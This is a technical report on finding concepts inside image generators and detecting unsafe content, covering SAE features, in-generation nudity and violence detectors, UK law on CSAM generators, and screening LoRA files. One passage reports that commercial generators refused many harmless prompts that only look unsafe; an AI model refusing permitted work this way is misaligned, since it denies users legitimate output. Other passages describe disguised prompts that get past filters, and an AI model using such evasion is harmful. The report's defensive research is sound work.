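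Naming thousands of features by hand takes too long, so researchers automate the naming. Surkov and colleagues showed GPT-4o pictures in which a feature was inactive, pictures with rising activation, and the strongest examples with the inactive regions masked out. GPT-4o then proposed names such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". This worked for only one of their four blocks, because features in the others had effects too subtle for GPT-4o to describe. Tinaz and colleagues avoided language models, which they considered unreliable about spatial detail. They generated pictures from 40,000 prompts, outlined the objects with existing vision models, and gave a feature an object's name if its active region overlapped the outline enough. This method finds objects well but cannot name a style, so they picked style features partly by looking at examples.

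An auditor looking for one concept may not need to name every feature. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the image embeddings of the patches that activate each feature most strongly, then matches a text query such as "sneakers" against those averages. The auditor can look at the patches behind each match before testing the feature.

Surkov and colleagues tested the feature names in the block where automatic naming worked. They generated pictures from the prompts closest in meaning to each name, and the feature was active somewhere in 60% of them, against 6% for random prompts. They also switched on one feature at a time with an empty prompt. The resulting pictures had an average CLIP similarity to the name of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the feature's own strongest examples and 0.12 for random pictures. On average, then, the names described what the features do. But an auditor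 who used one of these features to flag relevant prompts would miss about four in ten of them, although some of those misses come from poor names or from pictures that did not follow the prompt.

### What different blocks of SDXL-Turbo do

Surkov and colleagues switched off each of the 11 blocks of SDXL-Turbo that contain cross-attention and kept the four that affected the picture most. They trained SAEs with 5,120 features on the update that each of these four adds. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduced with ten active features.

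| Block | Place in the U-Net | Apparent role | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | downward half | overall composition | 73.7% |
| mid.0 | middle | unclear, perhaps abstract relations | 58.8% |
| up.0.0 | upward half | local detail | 64.2% |
| up.0.1 | upward half | colour, texture and style | 67.1% |

The researchers had first inferred the roles by looking at pictures, so they tested them by moving features between two generations. Both generations started from the same noise and used nearly identical prompts, such as one for a cute bunny and one for a cute pig. A segmentation model outlined the two animals. During the bunny generation, the researchers subtracted the features most typical of the bunny and added those most typical of the pig. They repeated this for 296 pairs of prompts covering nine kinds of edit.

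For the same amount of change to the original picture, edits using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features matched the new prompt more closely than edits using neurons in every category except object deletion, where deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. SAE features also beat a simple baseline that transferred whole activations. Yet this baseline was also highly effective, and the SAE edits approached it as the researchers transferred more features. Splitting the activations mainly let them transfer part of a change, which the baseline could not do.

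Most of the features the procedure selected for changes in colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of the rest came from up.0.0. It rarely selected features from down.2.1, even though adjusting these features by hand could change pictures drastically. This is probably because two pictures generated from the same noise already share a composition, so few composition features differ between them. An auditor who ranked blocks by this test alone would underrate down.2.1.

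The SAEs were trained only on single-step generations, but they also explained the activations well across SDXL-Turbo's four-step process and 20 steps of the original SDXL. An auditor could therefore train SAEs on the faster model and save most of the computation. However, SDXL-Turbo is a modified copy of SDXL, so the result does not suggest that an SAE would transfer to an unrelated model.

In SDXL, guidance amplifies only the difference between the prompted run and the empty-prompt run, so a feature added to both largely cancels out. When the researchers added a tiger-texture feature to both runs, no tiger texture appeared, even at double strength. Adding the feature to the prompted run and subtracting it from the empty-prompt run worked best. An auditor who added the feature to both runs could wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

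### Layout forms before style

To see how features change during generation, Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tried to predict the layout of pictures generated from 5,000 new prompts. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the regions whose active features had names similar in meaning to the noun, and compared the marked area with the object's outline in the finished picture.

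Areas predicted from first-step activations alone had an average intersection over union of about 0.26 with the actual areas. This measure is the overlap divided by the combined area, so two regions of equal size that score 0.26 share about 41% of their area. The prediction is rough, but the preview decoded at that step shows no trace of the scene. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of the process, partly because the automatic outlines used to score the predictions were imperfect.

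The researchers then changed features during the first 40%, the next 40% or the last 20% of image generation. In one experiment, they tried to confine each of ten kinds of object to a chosen quarter of the picture, for which the chance level is 25%. In another, they added a feature for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting to 1,000 prompts, and counted any rise in CLIP similarity to the target as a success.

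| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style successes | Average rise in similarity | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Changes made early in generation could move objects, but they rearranged the scene when the researchers tried to change its style. In the middle stage, style features changed the style and left the composition mostly in place. An attempt to move a book at that stage once turned a teacup in the chosen quarter of the image into a book and left the original book where it was. Late changes affected little beyond texture.

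The 78% success rate for the late intervention overstates its effect, because any rise in similarity counts as a success and the average rise was tiny. The layout comparison is also weak because the early intervention used a strength setting of 4,000 and the middle one only 400, so timing was not the only difference. The researchers needed the high setting partly because they intervened in the U-Net's middle block, which its skip connections bypass.

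These results seem to conflict with the prompt-switching experiments by Sammani and colleagues, in which style had to enter the prompt early. But a new prompt acts only through the model's processing of the words, whereas adding a feature changes the activations directly and may still work after the prompt has lost most of its influence. An auditor should therefore not use the latest step at which one method works to decide when to apply the other.

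### Diffusion transformers and the level of detail

Tinaz and colleagues expect transformers to learn similar features, because the training objective is similar. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained SAEs on all 28 layers of the transformer PixArt-alpha and found features for depth ("near", "far"), for classes such as eagles, and for parts such as beaks. They used one SAE per layer for all denoising steps and had it rescale and shift the activation according to the step:

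$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

This modestly lowered the squared error on new data, from 0.0123 to 0.0102. The features may also be less selective than the examples suggest. The dictionary has 73,728 features, and if the stated 5% sparsity refers to the dictionary, nearly 3,700 can be active at once, compared with 10 to 160 in the SDXL-Turbo study. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edits made with their features do not yet match those from the best specialised methods.

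The best layer for finding useful features depends on how fine a distinction the auditor needs. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained SAEs on several layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using pictures of pet breeds and of everyday object categories. They measured how much the class labels varied among the ten pictures that activated each feature most, so a lower score means a purer feature. For everyday categories, the middle block scored 9.35 and a later upsampling layer scored 21.33. For pet breeds, the upsampling layer scored 8.59, slightly better than the middle block's 9.48.

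The difference for pets is weak evidence by itself, because the score is the standard deviation of the numbers assigned to the classes, and pictures drawn at random from the 37 breeds would score roughly 10. A separate test is more convincing. In it, a small classifier identified the breed correctly 88.6% of the time from the upsampling layer and 70.0% from the middle block. In DiT, a diffusion transformer, a block near the middle of the stack also reached 88.6%. Someone looking for a general category such as "ship" could start in the U-Net's middle block, but someone who must distinguish similar subjects should also try the upsampling layers.

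### Drawing what a feature responds to

A name based on examples can only reflect what the examples contain. Szokalski and Modrzejewski check such names by creating an input that activates the feature as strongly as possible:

1. Find the denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the strongest.
2. Steer a generation with the feature to get a starting image, and encode it as a latent.
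3. Add the amount of noise that the network expects at the chosen step, run the network, and measure the feature's activation.
4. Adjust the latent slightly in the direction that raises the activation, while penalising extreme values and fine-grained noise.
5. Repeat about 100 times, then decode the result and compare it with the examples.

Optimising images for a feature takes about a minute on a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers applied this technique to an existing sparse autoencoder from SAeUron, a method for removing concepts. The examples for feature 9984 had no object or texture in common, so a person or a language model would have struggled to name it. The optimised images consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. When the researchers looked at the examples again, they saw that all of them were composed along that diagonal.

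The method's results depend on the analyst's settings. Every run collapsed into noise unless it began from a steered image, which may influence what the optimisation finds. The image for feature 14 first looked like a muddy crowd, then turned into cables when the researchers strengthened the requirement that the pattern survive small rotations and shifts. The cables matched the examples, but someone who had stopped earlier would have named the feature differently. The final image for feature 9984 activated it at up to 10.6, whereas normal pictures reached only 3 to 4, so the image exaggerates what the feature responds to in use.

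### Objections to SAE features

Critics of SAEs doubt that the dictionary describes the network at all, since another training run might produce a different one. The evidence comes mostly from language models. Surkov and colleagues cite preliminary results there that separate runs find largely the same features. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) cites later work titled *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. The main studies of image generators do not compare repeated runs on the same activations, so they do not settle the question. Tinaz and colleagues had to match features from different steps by the meaning of their names, since each SAE orders its features differently. An auditor can still use a feature that passes an intervention test, whether or not another run would find it. But the finding then applies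 only to that trained SAE, and a feature's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that the generator lacks the concept.

Even a large dictionary fails to capture much of the information in an activation. With 20 active features, the SAEs that Tinaz and colleagues trained on prompted activations explained between 45% and 65% of the variation. Using more active features reduces the error but makes each activation harder to interpret. When editing images, the Tinaz and Surkov teams both work around this by adding a feature's direction to the original activation, which leaves the unexplained part unchanged. This does not help with detection, because a concept in the unexplained part never appears in the list of features. Researchers have measured the size of the error on image generators many times, but this does not show which concepts the error contains.

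Some features may not represent anything in the picture. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only at certain corners or edges of the image, whatever it showed. They suspect that the SAE uses these to reduce its error when it cannot find enough meaningful features. An SAE also describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computes them. *DifFRACT* (2026) notes that researchers have to estimate the link between features before and after an MLP, a standard part of a transformer block, separately for each input.

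Features are named after they are found, and the names can sound more exact than they are. Shabalin and colleagues had a model describe each FLUX.1 feature and then judge which pictures fitted the description. SAE features scored better than most neurons, but so did features from a method that needs less compute and uses stored activations as its dictionary. On visual inspection, that method's features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's represented objects such as hats and faces. A high naming score therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor can use the feature. An intervention may also work only for some prompts. A feature for anime style changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Auditors should test a name on prompts that do not already suggest the concept, and at the denoising steps where they plan to use it.

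The most practical objection is that simpler methods may work as well. In language models, simple baselines have often matched SAEs, and one interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after reporting negative results on practical tasks. In the SDXL-Turbo image-editing experiments, SAEs did better than neurons and plain activation transfer in most categories. For recognition, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared simple classifiers on SAE features and on the original activations, though in networks that classify images, not in generators. With DINOv2, the SAE features raised accuracy on deliberately difficult photographs from 58.2% to 61.8% but lowered it on artistic renditions from 75.2% to 66.3%. With ResNet, they did worse than the original activations on all five test sets. An auditor who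 knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples should therefore train a linear probe first, and use an SAE if the probe falls short or if the aim is to find concepts that nobody has listed.

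## Detecting an unwanted concept while the image is being made

Companies that run image generators often already know what they want to keep out, such as nudity, graphic violence or particular cartoon characters. They can collect examples of each concept and train a detector for it without searching for features first. The detector reads activations from early in the generation and predicts whether the finished image will show the concept. The company can then stop the generation or change the activations to produce a harmless image. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) defines the task as classifying an image without having to finish it.

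### Building a detector

Someone building such a detector would go through these steps:

1. Write down what counts as the concept. Collect prompts that ask for it and harmless prompts that don't, including some that come close, such as a request for an anatomy chart.
2. Start generating images from the prompts, and record the activations at a few early steps.
3. Fit a simple classifier, usually a linear probe, to separate the two groups.
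4. Set the threshold on harmless prompts that played no part in the fitting, so that the detector flags only an acceptable share of them.
5. Count misses and false alarms on new prompts that differ in style and wording from the training set.

The training labels can come from the prompts or from the finished images. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used prompt labels to train a small network to classify the noise predicted by Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their data were 1,400 prompts from a collection of unsafe requests and 1,400 captions of everyday photographs. Labelling by prompt is easy, but the classifier may partly learn to tell photo captions from prompts written for image generators, and some unsafe prompts produce harmless images. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead label each generation by its finished image, which is closer to what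 a company wants to predict.

Checking for the concept at a later step saves less computation and is not always more accurate. The noise-based detector was 91% accurate at step 5 of 50, 81% at step 15 and 90% at step 50, so a builder has to measure accuracy at several steps.

A detector's threshold can matter as much as its signal. In the same study, OpenAI's text moderation service had an average AUROC of 0.91 but an accuracy of only 62% on evenly split data, because it ranked the prompts well but its threshold did not suit the test. The noise-based detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on openly unsafe prompts, but it flagged 26% of the harmless prompts when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the unsafe ones.

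### Comparing the prompted and unprompted runs

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, take their signal from guidance, which already requires a prompted and an unprompted run at each step. At one block in the middle of the network, they subtract the unprompted activations from the prompted ones:

$$D_t = H_t^{\text{prompt}} - H_t^{\text{empty}}$$

Both runs start from the same noisy latent, so the difference between their activations comes from the prompt. For each number in the activation, the researchers compute the average difference over all image regions and the root mean square difference, which measures size regardless of sign. If a prompt raises a number in half of the image and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero but the root mean square is not. Using both measures raised the detection rate from 86% with averages alone to 94.5%.

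They record these values at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose middle block has 1,280 numbers per activation, this gives 7,680 values per generation. They compress these to 128 values and fit a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe. More complex classifiers did no better on average.

Each detector covers one concept in one generator. The researchers fitted it on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless examples, without any prompts written to get past filters. They then scored 200 other harmless prompts and set the detector to flag a new generation if at most 14 of those 200 scored as high or higher. If the 200 prompts resemble what users send, this rule keeps the expected false-positive rate below 7.5%.

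The average false-positive rate was 4.2%. But detectors that used only step 5, 10 or 15, with thresholds set by the same rule, had rates of 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%. Those rates are well above the limit, which suggests that the harmless prompts used for testing differed from those used to set the threshold. A company would face the same problem if its users' requests changed over time.

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues used five generators, six collections of prompts about nudity and two about violence. They adjusted each detector to flag 5% of the harmless test prompts, then measured what share of the unsafe prompts it caught. The table gives the average of the nudity and violence rates for four of the generators.

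| Detector | What it reads | SD 1.4 | SDXL | SD 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | prompted minus unprompted activations | 95% | 95% | 92% | 96% |
| Yang, Shi and colleagues | predicted noise | 91% | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Wukong | intermediate features | 84% | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| GuardT2I | encoded prompt | 40% | 41% | 42% | 40% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | prompt text | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

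The new detector ranked first in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection. It stays accurate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image, both diffusion transformers, where the older internal detectors do worse. The choice of layer matters a lot. On Z-Image, the detection rate for violence was 42% at the first layer and 96% at layer 14.

These rates measure how well the detector recognises unsafe requests, which is easier than predicting unsafe pictures. Li and colleagues want to stop such requests whether or not they would succeed, because even a failed attempt can spoil the image. *InGuard* (2026), a study from Alibaba, reports that only 11% of the sexual prompts in one of the same collections, MMA-Diffusion, produced a pornographic picture on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version of Z-Image. The detector caught 93% of that collection's prompts on Z-Image, so most of the prompts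 it caught may not have produced a pornographic picture.

Reading the signal takes little extra computation because guidance already computes both sets of activations. Stopping after step 15 cut the time for a flagged generation by 61% to 72%, for example from 21.2 to 8.2 seconds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The method is poorly suited to some fast generators. If a model runs the network only once per step, the detector needs an extra run, and a four-step model finishes before step 5.

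### Weakening risky words in a diffusion transformer

In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the picture as it forms, so the user still receives an image. They work mainly on FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 blocks with 24 attention heads each. For every word in the prompt, they measure how strongly the image patches attend to it in each of the 1,368 heads. They average only the 5% of patches that attend to the word most strongly, because most objects fill a small part of the picture. The resulting 1,368 numbers serve as a signature of what the word contributes to the image.

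To test the signatures, the researchers collected them from 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of object. A classifier that gave each signature the label of its nearest neighbour was right 98.7% of the time. Accuracy was close to 100% at the first denoising step and about 94% at the last, so the method intervenes only in the early and middle steps.

During generation, the method compares each word's signature with an average signature for nudity and with those of 100 harmless objects. The word's risk score $r$ is its similarity to nudity minus its similarity to the closest harmless object. If the score is positive, the method lowers the raw attention value $m$ that image patches give to the word:

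$$\tilde m = m - 50\,\max(0, r)$$

A risk score of 0.04 subtracts 2 from a word's raw attention value. Attention weights depend exponentially on these values, so the word's weight falls to about 14% of its original value before the network rescales all the weights to add up to one. In heads that respond more to nudity than to harmless objects, the method counts similarity to harmless objects less, so it also catches words that only hint at nudity. In one example, it weakened the words "body" and "skin".

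On 100 explicitly sexual prompts, the method reduced detected sexual content to 45.9% of its original amount, compared with 61.3% for the best of six existing methods. Three people rated the pictures from 1 (not sexual) to 5 (clearly explicit), and the average rating fell from 3.7 to 2.4. On other prompts, the method reduced blood to 33% of its original amount, horror to 52%, weapons to 35% and drugs to 23%. On Qwen-Image, another diffusion transformer, it reduced sexual content to 38% of the original amount.

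The figure of 45.9% is hard to interpret because NudeNet, the automatic detector, also counts bellies, armpits and feet, which made up 44% of its detections in the original pictures. About 39% of the detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks remained, so the method did somewhat better on the parts that matter most. However, the test prompts came from the same source as the 100 prompts used to build the nudity signature, so the method may do less well on other prompts.

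People sometimes word their prompts to hide what they are asking for. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a simple list of forbidden words on four collections of such prompts. The table shows how much of the original sexual content remained.

| Prompt collection | Forbidden words | Attention method |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 97.1% | 40.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 100.0% | 28.3% |
| UnlearnDiff | 96.2% | 59.1% |
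| Ring-A-Bell | 32.2% | 69.2% |

The attention method did far better on the first three collections, where the word list was nearly useless. The word list did better on Ring-A-Bell because those prompts contain many explicit terms. A company can easily use both methods.

Unlike early stopping, this method adds time to every image, including harmless ones, raising the time per image from 5.8 to 8.2 seconds on the researchers' hardware. It also changes harmless images slightly, and more so as the multiplier increases. Raising the multiplier from 30 to 300 reduced the remaining sexual content from 63% to 30% but lowered the quality of harmless images. The study measures the finished images, so it does not show how often the risk score alone would miss a concept or flag a harmless word.

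### Filtering prompts and finished images instead

A prompt filter can reject a request before the generator starts, so it saves the most computation. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, prompt filters missed more than half of the unsafe requests, but this overstates their weakness. GuardT2I caught 59% of the nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 21% of the violent ones, which lowered its average. Its results also vary between studies. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, Yang, Shi and colleagues found that it could catch 95% with a false-positive rate of 10.5%, whereas Li and colleagues found that it caught about 55% at 5%. The comparison by Li and colleagues is newer, but its filters date from 2022 to 2024, so it is weak evidence of how well a current language model would screen prompts.

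Checking the finished image tests what the user would see, however the prompt is worded. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compare their method with such a check, so their results do not show that an internal signal is more accurate.

Alibaba's *InGuard* combines a classifier on the encoded prompt, a method that edits the encoding of risky prompts, and a detector that examines the preview of the clean latent partway through generation. On five recent generators, 97.9% to 98.8% of outcomes were safe, which matched or exceeded an ordinary prompt filter plus a checker of finished images. The larger gains were that it interfered with 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests and saved at least half the steps of flagged generations by stopping them midway. However, the training and test prompts came from the same benchmark, so the safety rate may be lower on other requests.

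Companies can also have a separate network inspect half-finished images, without reading the generator's activations. An ordinary image checker does not work on these images. When Yang, Pan and colleagues gave one the noisy images from step 20 of 50, it flagged them all. They therefore trained their own detector on noisy images, starting with nearly clean ones and gradually adding noisier ones from earlier steps. To save time, they replaced the decoder with a much simpler linear formula they could fit on as few as 100 examples.

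*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network to find an unsafe region and a second model to repaint it. It does this near the end of generation, because recognisable structure appears in the decoded images only after 70% to 80% of the process. The inspecting network found 78% of nudity and 89% of violence in its test images. Repairs took seven to eight seconds per inspected step on the older U-Net models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. With one kind of disguised prompt, the attack success rate fell from 7.0% to 1.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 8.3% to 7.0% on FLUX.1-dev.

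An internal detector is therefore most useful to a company that runs long generations on its own servers and receives many unsafe requests that its prompt filter misses. If the company stops 2% of generations and saves 65% of the time on each, it saves 1.3% of its total computation. When unsafe requests are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even at a low false-positive rate. A company that receives few unsafe requests would therefore gain little over checking finished images, unless it wants to repair images as they form.

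### Art, medicine and concepts nobody listed

A detector for nudity has to separate pornography from many legitimate pictures. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes requests for classical nude sculptures in a gallery, a Renaissance-style Venus and a textbook illustration of reproductive organs. A medical publisher would want the textbook illustration, while a children's website might reject all three. No detection threshold can resolve this disagreement about what a company should allow.

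Existing products have often refused harmless prompts. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote harmless prompts that look unsafe and sent them to several generators. In the category closest to sexual content, Google's Imagen 3 refused 68% of these prompts, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 62%, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, used through its API, refused 34%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an open-source checker of finished images, refused only 7.5%, but it also refused only 16.5% of the truly harmful prompts. Across categories, models that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

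Li and colleagues used the same benchmark to test their detector on 1,600 harmless prompts. It flagged 5.3% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while GuardT2I flagged 33% and 26%. But they had first adapted the detector with 200 other prompts from the benchmark, so the test prompts were similar to those used to adapt it. The benchmark is also divided equally among nine categories, including privacy and copyright, which a detector for nudity or violence is unlikely to flag. The false-positive rate for art and medicine alone could be much higher than 5.3%, so a company should measure it separately.

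Detecting a concept from a model's internals still requires defining that concept. Dhoot and colleagues present an oil painting of a nude Greek marble sculpture as an example of an unsafe image that their system repaired, but a museum would consider flagging it a false alarm.

Detectors also miss harmful content that their training labels don't cover. *GuardPaint* acknowledges that its network, which distinguishes only safe content, nudity and violence, would not detect racist stereotypes, however severe. *InGuard* covers five named cartoon characters and deliberately treats other copyrighted characters as harmless. Adding a concept means collecting new examples and fitting a new detector, and with the method of Li and colleagues, a company must do this for each generator.

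### Unfamiliar prompts and generators

A company should report a detector's results on each collection of prompts separately, because a high average can hide weak results on particular kinds of prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the detector by Li and colleagues caught every prompt in one nudity collection but only 78% of those in MMA-Diffusion. On a collection of violent prompts, it caught between 83% and 92%, depending on the generator. The training examples contained no disguised prompts, so these results show that the detector can generalise.

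Moving to a new generator can reduce accuracy more. Yang, Pan and colleagues trained one detector on images from five generators and tested it on four others, fitting only a new linear decoder for each. At step 20, it caught 88% of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 3, one of the generators it was trained on. Among the new generators, it caught 87% from Qwen-Image but 65% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. A company cannot assume that a detector will keep working after an upgrade, even within the same model family.

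The disguised prompts in these studies were also not written to defeat these particular detectors. Dhoot and colleagues warn that someone who knows how their inspecting network works could look for images it fails to flag. The same risk applies to detectors that read activations, so a company would need to test its detector against people trying to get past it, and repeat the test as their methods change.

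## Screening fine-tuned models without generating images

A detector that runs during generation doesn't help when people run a base model and a LoRA on their own machines, so a site that hosts LoRAs has to screen each file before making it available for download. When the site checks whether a LoRA can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), it has to do so without generating a test image.

The main American clearinghouse for CSAM reports received 67,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to figures cited by Suriyakumar and colleagues. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online, says it counted more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. CivitAI tries to prevent its own online generator from producing CSAM, but it still depends on users and outside organisations to report harmful LoRAs.

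### What British law lets a tester do

Testing is legally risky in Britain, as in America, because a tester who makes such an image by accident may commit an offence. The IWF (2025) pointed this out when the government proposed a remedy, which is now part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act also creates an offence aimed at the generators themselves.

| Provision | What it does | Status |
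|---|---|---|
| Section 72 | Makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a CSAM generator | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| Sections 111 and 112 | Let ministers create a legal defence for authorised testers | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Section 99 | Makes it an offence to make or supply tools for fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The image-generator offence covers programs and electronic information, so it would cover a LoRA file adapted for making CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years. Under the Act, the government makes regulations to set the date when the offence takes effect in England and Wales, while the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities decide when matching offences begin there. The government is bringing the Act in by stages, and a group of offences concerning pornographic images took effect on 6 November, according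 to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). Commencement regulations made after August may therefore have changed the position on section 72.

The power to authorise testers is in force, but it does not protect anyone by itself. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers must first write regulations that create the defence, and Parliament must approve them. Ministers must then authorise each tester, and they may attach conditions and charge fees. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and the IWF as examples of the intended testers.

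A hosting site commits no offence under section 72 by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it, or blocks access, once it knows. The section does not define how certain a host must be before it "knows", so a court might treat a flag from an unreliable automatic detector as a reason to investigate but not as knowledge.

Once the offence takes effect, an auditor who holds a harmful LoRA in order to examine it would possess a CSAM generator. The Act gives a defence to people who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and another to people who assist Ofcom with its online safety work. Avoiding image generation removes one legal risk, but an auditor still needs a lawful basis for holding the file.

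### Gaussian probing

Some methods avoid generating images but still need images as input. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues proposed prompt-agnostic image-free auditing (PAIA). According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, PAIA requires a small set of pictures of the concept the auditor is looking for. An auditor can collect pictures of a cartoon character or a celebrity, but collecting CSAM would be illegal.

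Gaussian probing, the method that Suriyakumar and colleagues developed, needs no pictures of the concept and no prompts. It uses the same kind of random latent from which every generation starts:

1. Attach the LoRA to its base model.
2. Draw a set of random latents and put each one through 30 denoising steps.
3. At every step, record the activations in a few chosen layers. Never run the decoder.
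4. Average the activations over all the steps and all the starting latents, which gives one list of numbers per LoRA.
5. Train a linear classifier on the lists from LoRAs with known labels, and apply it to new LoRAs.

With $m$ starting latents $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_m$ and $T$ steps, the list for a LoRA $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

where $H^{(t)}$ is the recorded activation at step $t$. The researchers justify the method with an approximation for small changes in the weights:

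$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu) - H^{(t)}(0;\nu) \approx J_t\,\Delta$$

The matrix $J_t$ contains the sensitivity of the activation to each weight. If a LoRA changes weights that hardly affect the computation, the activation hardly changes. Averaging over many random latents also cancels much of the variation specific to a single generation, leaving mostly the shift that the LoRA causes across generations.

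With 1,024 latents and 30 steps, each LoRA takes 30,720 passes through the network. The researchers cut this to 15,360 for some tests and to 120 for the largest model.

Screening "without generation" still involves denoising, and the intermediate latents could be decoded into previews. In its rules on image deletion orders, the British Act counts stored data that a computer can convert into a photograph as a photograph. Those rules serve another purpose, and Suriyakumar and colleagues do not discuss how a court would treat an undecoded latent. A platform would need legal advice, and could reduce the risk by discarding each latent as soon as the next step has used it.

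### What the classifier learns from

The researchers first tested Gaussian probing on legal material. For each of three base models, they trained 1,000 LoRAs on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, randomly varying the rank, learning rate, number of pictures and other training settings. The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly. So did a simpler classifier that used only a compressed copy of each LoRA's weights, without running the network.

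In a harder test, the researchers left one whole harmless dataset and one whole adult dataset out of training. The raw-weight classifier now did better than Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev but worse on SDXL. To find out why, the researchers trained both kinds of classifier to tell apart LoRAs trained on any two datasets, including pairs with the same kind of content. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the raw-weight classifier could distinguish even two harmless datasets, while Gaussian probing was close to chance on such pairs and succeeded only when one dataset was pornographic. The activations used in Gaussian probing therefore depended more on the pictures' content and less on which dataset they came from, whereas on SDXL they depended on both.

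On about 1,000 SDXL LoRAs uploaded to CivitAI, both methods again did about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.924 for Gaussian probing and 0.920 for raw weights. But a classifier given only the overall size of each layer's update was about as good as the raw-weight classifier. People who train adult LoRAs tend to choose different settings, and the median rank was 64 for adult LoRAs and 32 for harmless ones. The raw-weight classifier seemed to be using these differences as a shortcut.

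To test this, the researchers rescaled every layer's update to the same size and ran the trained classifiers again. The raw-weight classifier's AUROC fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.943. Rescaling also changes how strongly a LoRA affects the image, so the modified files did not behave exactly like the originals. Even so, the result shows that a platform should not trust a high score on raw weights until it has ruled out differences in training habits.

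### The test on illegal LoRAs

Organisations legally authorised to hold CSAM-specialised LoRAs let the team test the method on them without handing over any files. The classifier had to sort LoRAs into harmless, adult and CSAM categories. The harmless and adult LoRAs came from CivitAI.

The classifier recognised every illegal LoRA on all three base models. The last column of the table gives the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate.

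| Base model | Illegal LoRAs | Detected | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 81% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 95% |

If a detector catches each harmful LoRA with probability $p$, it catches all 18 with probability $p^{18}$. At $p = 0.815$, this is 2.5%, the cut-off for the lower end of the interval. A detector that misses almost one harmful LoRA in five could therefore have produced the perfect score on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The calculation assumes that the 18 files are independent, so if one person made several of them with the same pictures and settings, the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table.

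The classifier labelled fewer than 1% of harmless LoRAs as CSAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but 4.21% on FLUX.1-dev. The team used only four random latents per LoRA on FLUX.1-dev, compared with 512 on the other two models, because of limited computing power and strict security around the files. That may explain the higher rate, but FLUX.1-dev also differs from the other models in size and design. The classifier also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of adult LoRAs as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these may really have been trained on CSAM without CivitAI noticing, so they do not count all of them as errors.

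Raw weights did much worse at separating illegal LoRAs from the others, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. A list of raw weights has so many numbers that a classifier can't learn much from a few dozen examples.

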